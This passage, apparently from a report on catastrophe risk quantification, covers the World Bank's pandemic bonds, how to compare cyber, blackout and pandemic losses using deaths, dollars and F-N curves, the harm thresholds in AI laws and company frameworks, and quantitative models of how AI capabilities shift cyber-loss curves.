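The facility received the swap money on 24 April and the bond money on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Its steering body divided the total among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. All of the money had reached them by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

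### Was it too slow, too small or too expensive?

Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, said in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. That reasonably described the cash window, but the bonds paid out only after hundreds of deaths. Andrew Baker, a lawyer who has written about ways to revive the bonds, told Alloway that a sales pitch less focused on containing a virus would have caused less disappointment.

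The World Bank answers complaints that the payout was slow by emphasising that IDA countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the reported world total, when COVID-19 met all the conditions. That figure is for 31 March, more than two weeks before AIR's report and six weeks before the bond money arrived, so it makes the payout look earlier than it was. Meenan adds that those cases came from 59 countries, so there were already clear signs of a widespread crisis. Poor countries also had less capacity to test, so their true share of infections was probably higher. Still, many of them had most of their pandemic ahead of them, and they used the grants for protective equipment, tests and oxygen.

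The criticism of the bonds' size is harder to answer. The World Bank planned to spend $160 billion on its COVID-19 response over 15 months, more than 800 times the bonds' $196 million payout. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the scheme "a dumb idea" in an email and compared it to insuring a toaster. People normally insure against losses they can't afford, and the World Bank could have found the $196 million elsewhere. Kim replies that the facility had raised as much as it could at the time. Madhav and colleagues argue that no scheme could have covered the whole cost of COVID-19, so the payout should be judged by whether it added to the money that countries would otherwise have received.

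Soon after the sale, Stein and Sridhar (2017) warned in *Health as a "global public good"* that donors might pay too much and that the facility could draw money away from preventing outbreaks. In the end, donors paid $107.2 million and countries received $195.84 million. These totals are weak evidence that the price was fair, because the three years happened to include a pandemic. Using AIR's probabilities, the expected payout over three years was about $64 million, or about 60 cents per dollar of premium.

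Gunther Kraut of Munich Re, which helped to design the facility, defends the premium as reasonable for a new product. The low price multiples support that view if AIR's probabilities were about right. But the multiples don't resolve Jonas's objection that a government should borrow before it buys insurance, because borrowing is cheaper, and that the World Bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies through IDA.

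Alloway reports that bond investors earned $96 million in interest. At the stated risk margins, about $79 million of that paid them for taking on pandemic risk. The rest was roughly what they could have earned from safe deposits, so the total makes the deal look more generous than it was.

Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re, the other reinsurer behind the design, accepts that the first attempt was imperfect but still supports arranging money in advance under fixed rules. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews the facility and three vaccine-financing schemes and concludes that such schemes offer doubtful value for money in preparing for pandemics.

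### What replaced the facility

The World Bank planned a second round and advertised for a modeller in April 2019 (World Bank's *Selection of Expert Risk Modeling Engagement for PEF 2.0* (2019)), but it had reportedly dropped the plan by July 2020 (Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* (2020)). It let the remaining bonds mature that month and closed the facility in April 2021. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion article for Devex, argued that the pandemic was a reason to arrange more financing in advance.

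A second round of bonds would probably have cost more, because investors had bought the first partly to diversify, and the losses came while COVID-19 was also hurting their other investments. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, one of the buyers, said the firm would probably have invested again if the new bonds had excluded COVID-19.

No single scheme has taken over the facility's role. The closest is the Pandemic Fund, whose board adopted its rules in September 2022 (Pandemic Fund, *Operations Manual*, 2022). It mainly pays for prevention and preparedness, which the old facility could not do. It had raised $1.85 billion by the time of Tacheva and colleagues' review. In emergencies, its rules also allow it to send money through organisations and projects it already supports (Pandemic Fund, 2025). Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poorer countries, started a separate $500 million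 fund in 2024. A committee advised by the WHO decides when to use the money.

A committee can respond to a virus that wasn't listed in advance. But Madhav and colleagues warn that with a committee, it is hard for countries to predict which events will qualify and for modellers to estimate the probability of a payout. Parametric cover still exists on a smaller scale. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, has a policy for Senegal that pays early in an outbreak of Ebola or a related virus, once laboratories have confirmed a set number of cases.

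The World Bank's pandemic bonds have no known successor as of late 2026. The Bank still sells catastrophe bonds in the same format, such as a $200 million bond in May 2026 that protects Jamaica against storms (World Bank (2026)). The term "pandemic bond" is also used for ordinary debt. *Advancing sustainable financing through pandemic bond* counts over 2.3 trillion yuan of Chinese "pandemic bonds" in 2020 and 2021, which were meant to raise money during COVID-19. Investors in these bonds did not lose their principal if an outbreak reached a set size.

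### Bonds that pay on death rates

Extreme-mortality bonds, such as Swiss Re's Vita Capital series, instead protect life insurers and reinsurers. They pay according to an index of national death rates, whichever virus is responsible. The index gives more weight to the groups the sponsor insures.

Suppose 70% of a sponsor's risk is in the United States and 30% is in Britain. In a bad year, death rates among people like its customers are 16% above normal in the United States and 10% above normal in Britain. The index is then

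0.7 × 116 + 0.3 × 110 = 114.2

where 100 is a normal year. If the bond attaches at 110 and is exhausted at 120, investors lose 42% of their money. They would lose the same amount if no laboratory had tested a single patient, because the index includes every registered death. This is also the type of bond on which Swiss Re's investors lost their whole $120 million.

Such an index follows a life insurer's losses closely, but national statistics take months to collect and many poor countries don't register all deaths. It would also be useless against Ebola. Congo has around 100 million people, so 2,300 deaths over two years would barely change its death rate, and the change would appear too late to help contain the outbreak. A life insurer can wait for the figures because it needs the money to pay claims, but a health ministry needs the money while there are still few deaths.

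The designers of the World Bank's bonds therefore had to use confirmed cases and deaths, which the WHO could publish within days. Those numbers depend on testing as well as on the disease. Madhav and colleagues call it a "cruel irony" that the countries most in need of a payout may lack the laboratories to confirm that they qualify. The prospect of a payout can also change the numbers, because it gives a country a reason to look harder for cases.

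Even a correct count can trigger a payout too late to be useful. In one of Madhav and colleagues' examples, a bond pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus, but the 20th person to die is the last patient, so the money arrives when the outbreak is over. Requiring the outbreak to be growing before the bond pays would prevent that, but the same requirement delayed the COVID-19 payout.

The size of a payout was a poor guide to an outbreak's harm. A mild influenza pandemic could have triggered a payout of the whole $275 million of Class A. COVID-19, which killed millions, triggered $196 million, and Congo's Ebola epidemic triggered nothing. AIR could check each threshold against published data, but even perfect data would not have put the payouts in order of harm.

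## Putting cyber and pandemic losses on one severity scale

Ranking harms requires a unit, such as insured loss, economic loss or deaths. Risk assessors can also convert deaths into money and add them to the economic loss, or keep deaths and dollars on separate curves. The choice can reverse a ranking, as happened with COVID-19.

### COVID-19 compared with three hurricanes

In May 2020, Lloyd's estimated that the pandemic would cost non-life insurers $107 billion in claims that year. It put the claims from hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017 at $144 billion.

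| | 2017 hurricanes | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $144 billion | $107 billion |
| Economic loss | about $265 billion | $13.8 trillion |
| Deaths | about 3,000 | 11 to 12 million by the end of 2021 |

The economic loss from COVID-19 is the International Monetary Fund's 2022 estimate of lost output up to 2024, and the death toll is the one that Madhav and colleagues use. COVID-19 caused about 50 times as much economic loss as the hurricanes and more than 3,000 times as many deaths, but slightly less insured loss. The insured figures are rough. Including life insurance claims would raise the pandemic's total, but non-life insurers later reported claims of less than half the Lloyd's estimate.

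Insurers need to know the insured loss from a disaster, but it depends on who bought which policies and is a poor measure of the disaster's size. For example, Lloyd's has described an attack on a payments system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion, while companies paid only about $9.2 billion in cyber premiums in 2022 (Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023)). Even if every cyber policy in the world paid its full limit, insurers would cover only about an eighth of that loss, based on Pain's estimate of those limits.

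### A blackout compared with a pandemic

The most extreme variant of the Lloyd's blackout scenario costs the US economy $1,024 billion over five years, not counting deaths. To compare this with a pandemic that kills one million people, an analyst can convert the deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, as Fan and colleagues did for influenza. US government departments use values somewhat above $10 million per death.

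At $10 million per life, the pandemic's deaths cost $10 trillion, about ten times as much as the blackout, before counting any lost output. If a life is valued at less than about $1 million, the blackout costs more than the deaths.

The blackout would also kill people. Epidemiologists attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout, which lasted roughly a day there. At the same rate per person and day, the extreme variant would kill about 14,000 people. That would add $140 billion to its cost, too little to change the ranking. Deaths might rise faster in the third week without power, but to match the pandemic, the blackout would have to kill about 900,000 people, or one in a hundred of the region's residents.

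The two events are much closer when measured by lost output. COVID-19 cost roughly $1 million of output per death, so a pandemic with a million deaths and the same ratio would cost about $1 trillion, similar to the blackout. The averages that Fan and colleagues used for influenza imply only about $110,000 per death, or $110 billion for a million deaths. The difference depends largely on how much people and governments restrict normal life, so the death toll alone doesn't determine the economic loss.

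Comparing insured losses could make either a cyberattack or a pandemic look more severe. In AIR's pandemic scenario, life insurers pay about $121,000 per death in seven rich countries, while deaths elsewhere, which make up 97% of the total, add nothing to the insured loss.

| Unit | Extreme blackout | Pandemic with 1 million deaths | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $71 billion | $3 billion (deaths spread as in AIR's scenario) to $121 billion (all in the seven countries), life claims only | Depends on where people die |
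| Lost output | $1.0 trillion | $0.1 trillion to $1 trillion | Blackout, or about equal |
| Deaths | perhaps 14,000 | 1 million | Pandemic |
| Deaths at $10 million each, plus lost output | $1.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion to $11 trillion | Pandemic |
| Deaths at $100,000 each, plus lost output | $1.0 trillion | $0.2 trillion to $1.1 trillion | Usually the blackout |

The last two rows count some losses twice, because people's willingness to pay for safety partly reflects the income they would lose by dying. The error is small if most of the lost output comes from closures and caution rather than deaths.

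The victims' ages also affect the size of the loss. An analyst might value each lost year of life at $250,000, which gives $10 million for someone with 40 years left. A million deaths would then cost $2.5 trillion if the victims had 10 years left on average, or $12.5 trillion if they had 50. An epidemic that kills mostly old people would therefore rank far below one with the same death toll that kills many young adults, as the 1918 influenza did.

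### Should a life have the same value everywhere?

Values as low as those in the bottom row of the table follow from a standard method. Before any adjustment for age, Fan and colleagues' income-based values are $8 million per death in a country with an average income of $50,000 and $70,000 in one with an average income of $1,000. A million deaths in the poorer country would be valued at $70 billion, about a fifteenth of the loss from the blackout.

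Many people find it unacceptable to value deaths in rich countries more highly than deaths in poor ones. In 1995, a chapter written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did so by a factor of more than ten, and governments of developing countries protested. Using a single worldwide value avoids this objection but raises other ethical problems.

One problem is paternalism. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth $1,000 per person. To pay that, someone who earns $1,000 a year would have to give up their entire income, including what they spend on food. A health ministry in a poor country that applied this value would spend money on reducing small risks when its citizens would rather spend it on schools. But if rich countries used a value low enough to suit that ministry, they would spend far less on safety than their citizens want.

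This objection is strongest when people pay for their own protection. It is weaker when an AI developer would pay for precautions against harm its product might do to people around the world. Valuing the victims by their incomes would justify spending less to protect the poor, even though they had no say in the decision. An equal value per death (or per year of life) therefore seems more defensible for comparing worldwide harms, even if it is a bad guide to a poor country's budget.

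Other critics reject any conversion between deaths and dollars. At $10 million per life, a loss of $10 each for a million people counts as much as one death. Some philosophers argue that no number of trivial losses should outweigh a death, so changing the dollar value would not satisfy them. Economists usually reply that governments already make such trade-offs when they decide how much to spend on road safety, and that stating the value at least makes decisions consistent.

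### Keeping deaths and dollars separate

An assessor can put off choosing a dollar value for a life by publishing two curves for each peril, one in deaths and one in dollars. If one peril's curve is higher on both measures, that peril ranks as worse at any positive value of life. Otherwise, the assessor can report the value of life at which the ranking changes, such as the $1 million in the example above.

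Separate curves for deaths and dollars lose some information about which losses occur together. Suppose one peril has a 0.4% yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people and does $100 billion of damage. Another has a 0.4% yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people but does no damage, and a separate 0.4% chance of one that does $100 billion of damage but kills no one. Both perils have the same curve in deaths and the same curve in dollars. At $10 million per life, however, the first has a 0.4% chance of a $200 billion loss, and the second has about a 0.8% chance of a $100 billion loss. The modeller should therefore publish the event set, with a column for deaths and another for dollars. Readers can then apply their own value of life and sort the events by total loss.

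### The Lloyd's series on systemic risks

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have put several perils on one scale by estimating how much world GDP each would cost over five years. Lloyd's (2024) covers a pandemic, and Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* covers an attack on a payments system. The series also includes Lloyd's scenarios for a geopolitical conflict and a solar storm. The storm's range and expected loss come from Delaney's *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* (2025).

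| Scenario | Least severe | Most extreme | Average | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical conflict | $7.8 trillion | $50 trillion | $14.5 trillion | | |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion | $41.7 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $396 billion | 2.9% |
| Cyberattack on payments | $2.3 trillion | $16 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | 4.0% |
| Solar storm | $1.2 trillion | $9.1 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $17 billion | 0.7% |

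The average is the loss if the event happens, with three levels of severity weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss is that average multiplied by the probability of the event, so dividing one by the other gives the last column. Extreme weather that causes food and water shortages has an average loss of $5 trillion, according to The Insurer's *Lloyd’s “low-likelihood” systemic risk scenario pegs global extreme weather losses at $5trn*.

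Lloyd's does not make clear what period its probabilities cover. In its notes on method, it defines probability as the chance of the scenario in the next five years, but it also calls the expected loss an "average annual loss". It gives the least severe cyberattack a "1 in 30-year probability", which The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports as a chance of about 3.3%. If 3.3% is the yearly chance, the chance over five years is about 16%. If it is the five-year chance, the return period is about 150 years.

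Losses within the series can be compared without knowing whether the probabilities cover one year or five, provided that Lloyd's used the same period for every peril. The pandemic's expected loss is then 2.8 times the cyberattack's. Comparisons with other models do depend on the period. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, which is consistent with Lloyd's 2.9% if that is a yearly figure. If the 2.9% covers five years, Lloyd's yearly estimate is only about a quarter of theirs.

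The low end of the pandemic range is also hard to believe. *Human pandemic*, by Lloyd's, gives SARS and MERS as historical references for its least severe level, a "localised epidemic" with low transmission. A common estimate of the cost of SARS is about $40 billion. The scenario's loss at this level is $7.3 trillion, which is more than 100 times that and over half of the IMF's estimate for COVID-19, the reference for the middle level. There is even less historical evidence for the cyber figures, and Lloyd's acknowledges that the cost and frequency of such an attack are difficult to model.

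GDP also leaves out most of the harm in a deadly pandemic. A retired person's death barely reduces output, and *The economic impact*, the Lloyd's account of the pandemic losses, contains no death toll. At the extreme level, the virus kills more than 5% of the people who catch it. If it infected a tenth of the world, at least 40 million people would die. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths would add up to a loss of $400 trillion, nearly ten times the GDP loss.

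Dollar totals also give more weight to richer places. Lloyd's finds that North America has the largest loss from the pandemic, at $3.2 trillion, but that some countries in Africa, South America and South Asia would probably lose the largest share of their economies.

### F–N curves and tolerable risk

Safety regulators more often count deaths. An F–N curve is an EP curve for deaths. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. Engineers have drawn such curves for nuclear power since the 1970s, and also for chemical plants and dams.

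Regulators can then add a line that separates tolerable from intolerable risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people has a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000. Analysts often extend this point into a line by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer:

F = 0.01/N

For 100 deaths, this gives 1 in 10,000 a year. Britain's nuclear regulator is stricter about accidents that kill 100 or more people. Its basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year and its long-term objective is 1 in 10 million. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites have used a steeper line, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The steeper line reflects a judgement that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. The US Bureau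 of Reclamation also plots its dams on such charts, but its guideline for a single dam is an average of 0.001 deaths a year.

Some researchers in AI governance have proposed thresholds of this kind for AI. An F–N line would improve on a plain threshold of harm because it limits how likely an event may be at each level of severity. Someone would still have to decide what the line applies to, such as a single developer or all developers together. If 20 AI developers each had a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of causing 50 deaths, the combined chance would be about 1 in 250. To keep the total at 1 in 5,000, the line for each developer would have to be much lower.

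Regulators can't simply extend a factory's line to global disasters either. At 10 million deaths, the formula allows a yearly chance of 1 in a billion, while the chance of a natural pandemic that deadly is about 4% in Madhav and colleagues' model. For AI, the relevant quantity is how much frequency it adds to the existing curve. Even a tiny proportional increase in pandemic risk would far exceed the factory's limit.

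A plant can also fail an F–N test while a more dangerous plant passes. Suppose one plant has a single possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 4,000 years. It fails the British test, though it causes only 0.0125 deaths a year on average. Another plant has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, at frequencies exactly on the line. It passes, but causes about 0.075 deaths a year on average, six times as many. A regulator should look at the average as well as the line.

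### Exchange rates in AI rules

Laws and company policies on AI set thresholds in both people and money, and dividing one by the other gives an implied exchange rate.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. An amended version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's definition and takes effect in January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's bill text also has California's thresholds.

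OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to comply with laws such as California's, sets the thresholds at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss (OpenAI (2026)).

| Rule | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
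|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damages | $10 million |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | About $100 million |

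The last rate divides $100 billion by 1,000 people. Because the wording is so loose, anything from $10 million to $1 billion would fit.

The implied rates are useful for finding inconsistencies, but they are poor evidence of what lawmakers think a life is worth. New York's amendment doubled its rate, apparently to match California rather than to revise the value of a life. The thresholds are round numbers, and the laws treat a serious injury like a death. The laws also join the thresholds with "or", so they don't add deaths and damage together. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage crosses neither threshold, although it would count as $1.7 billion at $20 million per person.

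The definitions also differ in which financial losses they count. The blackout's lost output clearly counts as economic damage under the Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property. Repairing the generators costs $0.6 billion in the standard variant, so whether the blackout meets SB 53's monetary threshold could depend on whether a court treated lost business as a loss of "intangible property". However, with 93 million people in the affected region, the blackout would very probably kill or seriously injure more than 50, which would meet the law's separate casualty threshold.

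Even then it might not qualify. SB 53 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An attack on the grid would therefore seem to fall outside the law if criminals closely directed the AI system they used, however large the losses. Human direction would not exclude a pathogen release by terrorists who had expert-level help from an AI system.

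None of these thresholds includes a numerical probability. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so two developers could agree on a model's loss curve but still disagree about whether the model poses a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's higher threshold may change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September it still used the framework to classify its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). That classification describes what the model can do and does not give the yearly probability of any given amount of harm.

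### Which part of the curve to compare

Even with a common unit, whether cyberattacks or pandemics rank higher can depend on the size of loss. Taken at face value, the Lloyd's figures imply a 4% chance of a cyberattack that costs more than $2 trillion and a 2.9% chance of a pandemic that does. For losses above $5 trillion, the chance of a pandemic is still 2.9%, but the chance of a cyberattack falls to 0.7% or less because the least severe attack costs less than that.

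Each of the usual summary measures has a drawback. Average annual loss may depend mostly on where the modeller caps the losses, and the 1-in-200 PML would miss a peril that kills a billion people once in 1,000 years. Tail value at risk would include that peril, but readers can't tell from the figure whether it comes from one enormous event or several smaller ones.

For AI risk, the most useful summary is probably the yearly chance, with and without AI, of exceeding a few fixed levels of harm, such as 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, and matching levels in dollars. Fixed levels also match the way laws define catastrophe. The summary should also include the average annual loss, because a peril can cause a great deal of harm through events that each stay just below a threshold.

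### Irreversible harm

A loss curve measured over five years can't distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one. Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and does not grow. A 5% loss in one year, followed by full recovery, costs $5 trillion. A permanent 1% loss also costs $5 trillion over five years, but $50 trillion over 50 years. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the economy fully recovers from the cyberattack by the third year, but struggles to recover from the extreme pandemic within five. The five-year figures therefore probably understate the pandemic's losses more than the cyberattack's.

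Human extinction is the last point on an F–N curve, at about 8 billion deaths, and looks only 1% worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between those two outcomes is far greater than the difference between the 99% disaster and no disaster at all, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. The curve counts only deaths, so it leaves out future generations whichever view is right.

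A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, about 300 times fewer than the 2.5 million from natural pandemics in Madhav and colleagues' model. Someone who gives weight to future generations might still rank the extinction risk higher. Converting the deaths into money doesn't settle the ranking. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to 800 years of world output, but the $10 million figure comes from people's choices about small personal risks in a world they expect to continue.

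Harm to institutions has no natural unit. A forged video that changes an election result might kill nobody and leave GDP untouched for years. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists election interference and the undermining of democratic processes among the risks of harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to manipulation as at an early stage. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). A serious harm could therefore receive less attention because nobody has found a way to measure it.

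*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts must be able to describe and distinguish harmful events before they can assign probabilities to them. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the standard terms, tests and reporting systems used to count drug side effects. Researchers can now identify liver damage with a laboratory test and add up the cases. Analysts could also count cancelled elections or court orders that a government ignored, but they would have no agreed way to compare one cancelled election with 1,000 deaths. Leaving institutional harms out of a total counts them as zero, so an assessor who publishes a loss curve should describe them separately.

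## Estimating how AI shifts the cyber and pandemic curves

A modeller can estimate how much risk a particular AI capability adds by drawing the loss curve for cyberattacks or pandemics twice, once assuming people have the capability and once assuming they don't. The added risk is the gap between the two curves. If the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 2% without the capability and 2.4% with it, the capability adds 0.4 percentage points.

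The size of the gap depends on what "without" means. A developer deciding whether to release a new model would use as its baseline a world that still has search engines and last year's models. An insurer checking whether its old claims are still a good guide would compare today with the years those claims came from, so its gap will usually be wider.

### Frequency, severity and dependence

If AI makes events more frequent, the curve moves up. Say that events above some size happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, or about once in 50 years. AI affects 10% of them and triples the rate of that part. The new rate is

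0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.024

and the return period falls from 50 years to about 42. In general, if AI affects a share s of the events and multiplies their rate by m, the total rate grows by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

Starting from a return period of 50 years, this gives:

| Share of events that AI affects | Return period if AI triples their rate | Return period if AI multiplies their rate by ten |
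|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 25 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 17 years | 5 years |

Tripling the rate of 10% of events therefore adds more risk than increasing the rate of 1% of events tenfold. Uplift experiments measure something close to m, but they don't measure s.

If AI makes each event more severe, the curve moves to the right. On a power law with a tail index of 1.25, roughly the figure for Beazley's catastrophe bond, doubling every loss multiplies the chance of exceeding a given large loss by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The effect is larger where the curve is steeper. In Madhav and colleagues' pandemic model, doubling every death toll would raise the yearly chance of more than 220 million deaths from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is the current chance of more than 110 million. The chance of more than 22 million deaths would rise only from 2.9% to about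 4%.

If losses follow a power law, an insurer couldn't tell from its largest claims whether attacks had become more frequent or more costly. Making events 2.4 times as frequent produces the same tail as doubling the cost of each one. The number of small incidents would help distinguish the two, because it rises only if attacks become more frequent.

AI can also make victims more likely to suffer losses at the same time, which fattens the tail. In the earlier example, 1,000 insured companies each had an independent 1% chance of a claim. If they all adopt the same AI service, that chance might fall to 0.81% in most years but rise to 20% in the one year out of 100 when the service fails badly. The average is still 10 claims a year, and the 1-in-50-year number of claims falls from 17 to 15, but the 1-in-200-year number rises from 19 to about 200.

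### What cyber modellers have done so far

Guy Carpenter and CyberCube made an early attempt to fit AI into a catastrophe model in 2024. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* sorts AI's possible effects by the parts of CyberCube's model: how often an event happens, how many companies it hits, and how much each company loses. AI could help attackers find flaws and write convincing emails faster, so more small campaigns would grow large enough to count as catastrophes. It could also help attackers stay hidden in a network for longer, which tends to increase the damage.

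The two companies then imagined AI versions of two real attacks. In 2018 and 2019, criminals used the Ryuk ransomware to extort large organisations, demanding up to $12.5 million. With AI, such malware could keep rewriting its own code so that security software failed to recognise it. However, malware that contacts an outside AI service for new code may be easier to detect.

The other attack was the 2017 theft of 163 million records from the credit bureau Equifax. Only 265 of the thieves' 9,000 database queries returned personal information. AI could have picked out the valuable data faster and disguised the outgoing traffic that eventually exposed the theft. But the stolen records already covered almost half of all Americans, so AI had limited room to make the Equifax theft worse. An attack on several credit bureaus at once, which Guy Carpenter also mentions, would be a bigger change.

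Neither example comes with a rate or a dollar loss. They indicate which way AI could move the curve, but not how far.

Defenders use AI too, which can reverse the effect. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempted attacks, while defensive AI cuts the chance that each one succeeds from 10% to 6%. Successful attacks then rise by 20%. If the chance falls to 4% instead, they drop by 20%. Guy Carpenter expected defenders to have the advantage, other things being equal, because they have better access to advanced AI and to data from their own systems. It also expected smaller and less prepared companies to miss much of this benefit.

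Two years later, Claude Mythos made the question more urgent. Anthropic initially withheld the model from general release and gave a preview to leading technology and security firms so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), CyberCube welcomes this but doubts that defenders will keep their lead for long.

CyberCube used the occasion to review how much results vary from year to year in its models. It measures this variation by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. If an insurer with $100 million of premiums planned for $50 million of claims, a 10-point rise in the loss ratio would mean $60 million of claims.

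| Rise in loss ratio compared with plan | Chance in CyberCube's models |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% |
| 20 points | 10% |
| 30 points | Low single digits |

These chances are the models' current settings for bad years in general, not an estimate of what Mythos will do. Comparing the chances with and without Mythos would require a second set of figures. The last row has a precedent in 2019, when loss ratios across the US industry rose by an average of 30 points after the discovery of BlueKeep, a serious software flaw, and the spread of ransomware that criminals could rent. That doesn't contradict the model, since an event with a 3% yearly chance has a 26% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

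CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less reluctant to cause visible disruption. CyberCube thinks both may now be true. An insurer could run the model in its normal and high modes and use the difference between the results to estimate the effect of AI. The estimate would be very rough, because a war could also make attackers bolder.

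If AI makes victims more likely to suffer losses together, raising the frequency of events in a model will not capture that change. According to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*, CyberCube found that insurers treat AI as a "force multiplier" within their existing loss categories. CyberCube argues that modellers may have to add new events, such as the failure of a major AI provider, if companies come to depend on AI for critical operations. Some of the new dependence may come from defensive AI, which could reduce losses in ordinary years but increase them in the worst years. Guy Carpenter warns that security tools need powerful access to a company's systems, as CrowdStrike's did, so an error in a widely used AI security tool could halt operations at many companies at once.

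### Quantitative models of cyber misuse

AI safety researchers have approached the problem from the attacker's side. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Most of the core team work at SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model has four main inputs:

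expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, if 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 10%, the chance of success by 30% (to 6.5%) and damage per success by 10%, the expected loss almost doubles to $94 million, because the increases multiply.

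An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% more than doubles that, to 16.8%. AI that helps a little at every step can therefore increase the chance of success more than AI that helps a lot at only one.

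Murray and colleagues estimated the inputs for attacks without AI from past incidents, threat reports and expert advice. For attacks that use AI, they used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this format reduces overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to get a distribution for the yearly loss.

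A model with ten inputs and five levels of difficulty requires 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected loss, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. Part of that reduction is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very large losses that had raised the average.

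The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The other eight scenarios used only simulated experts, so their results could be far too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

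*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, defends relying on experts on the grounds that AI-assisted attacks lack precedents. It notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear engineers can test a pump thousands of times, and nobody has comparable data on how the number of criminals changes with an AI model's score on a hacking test.

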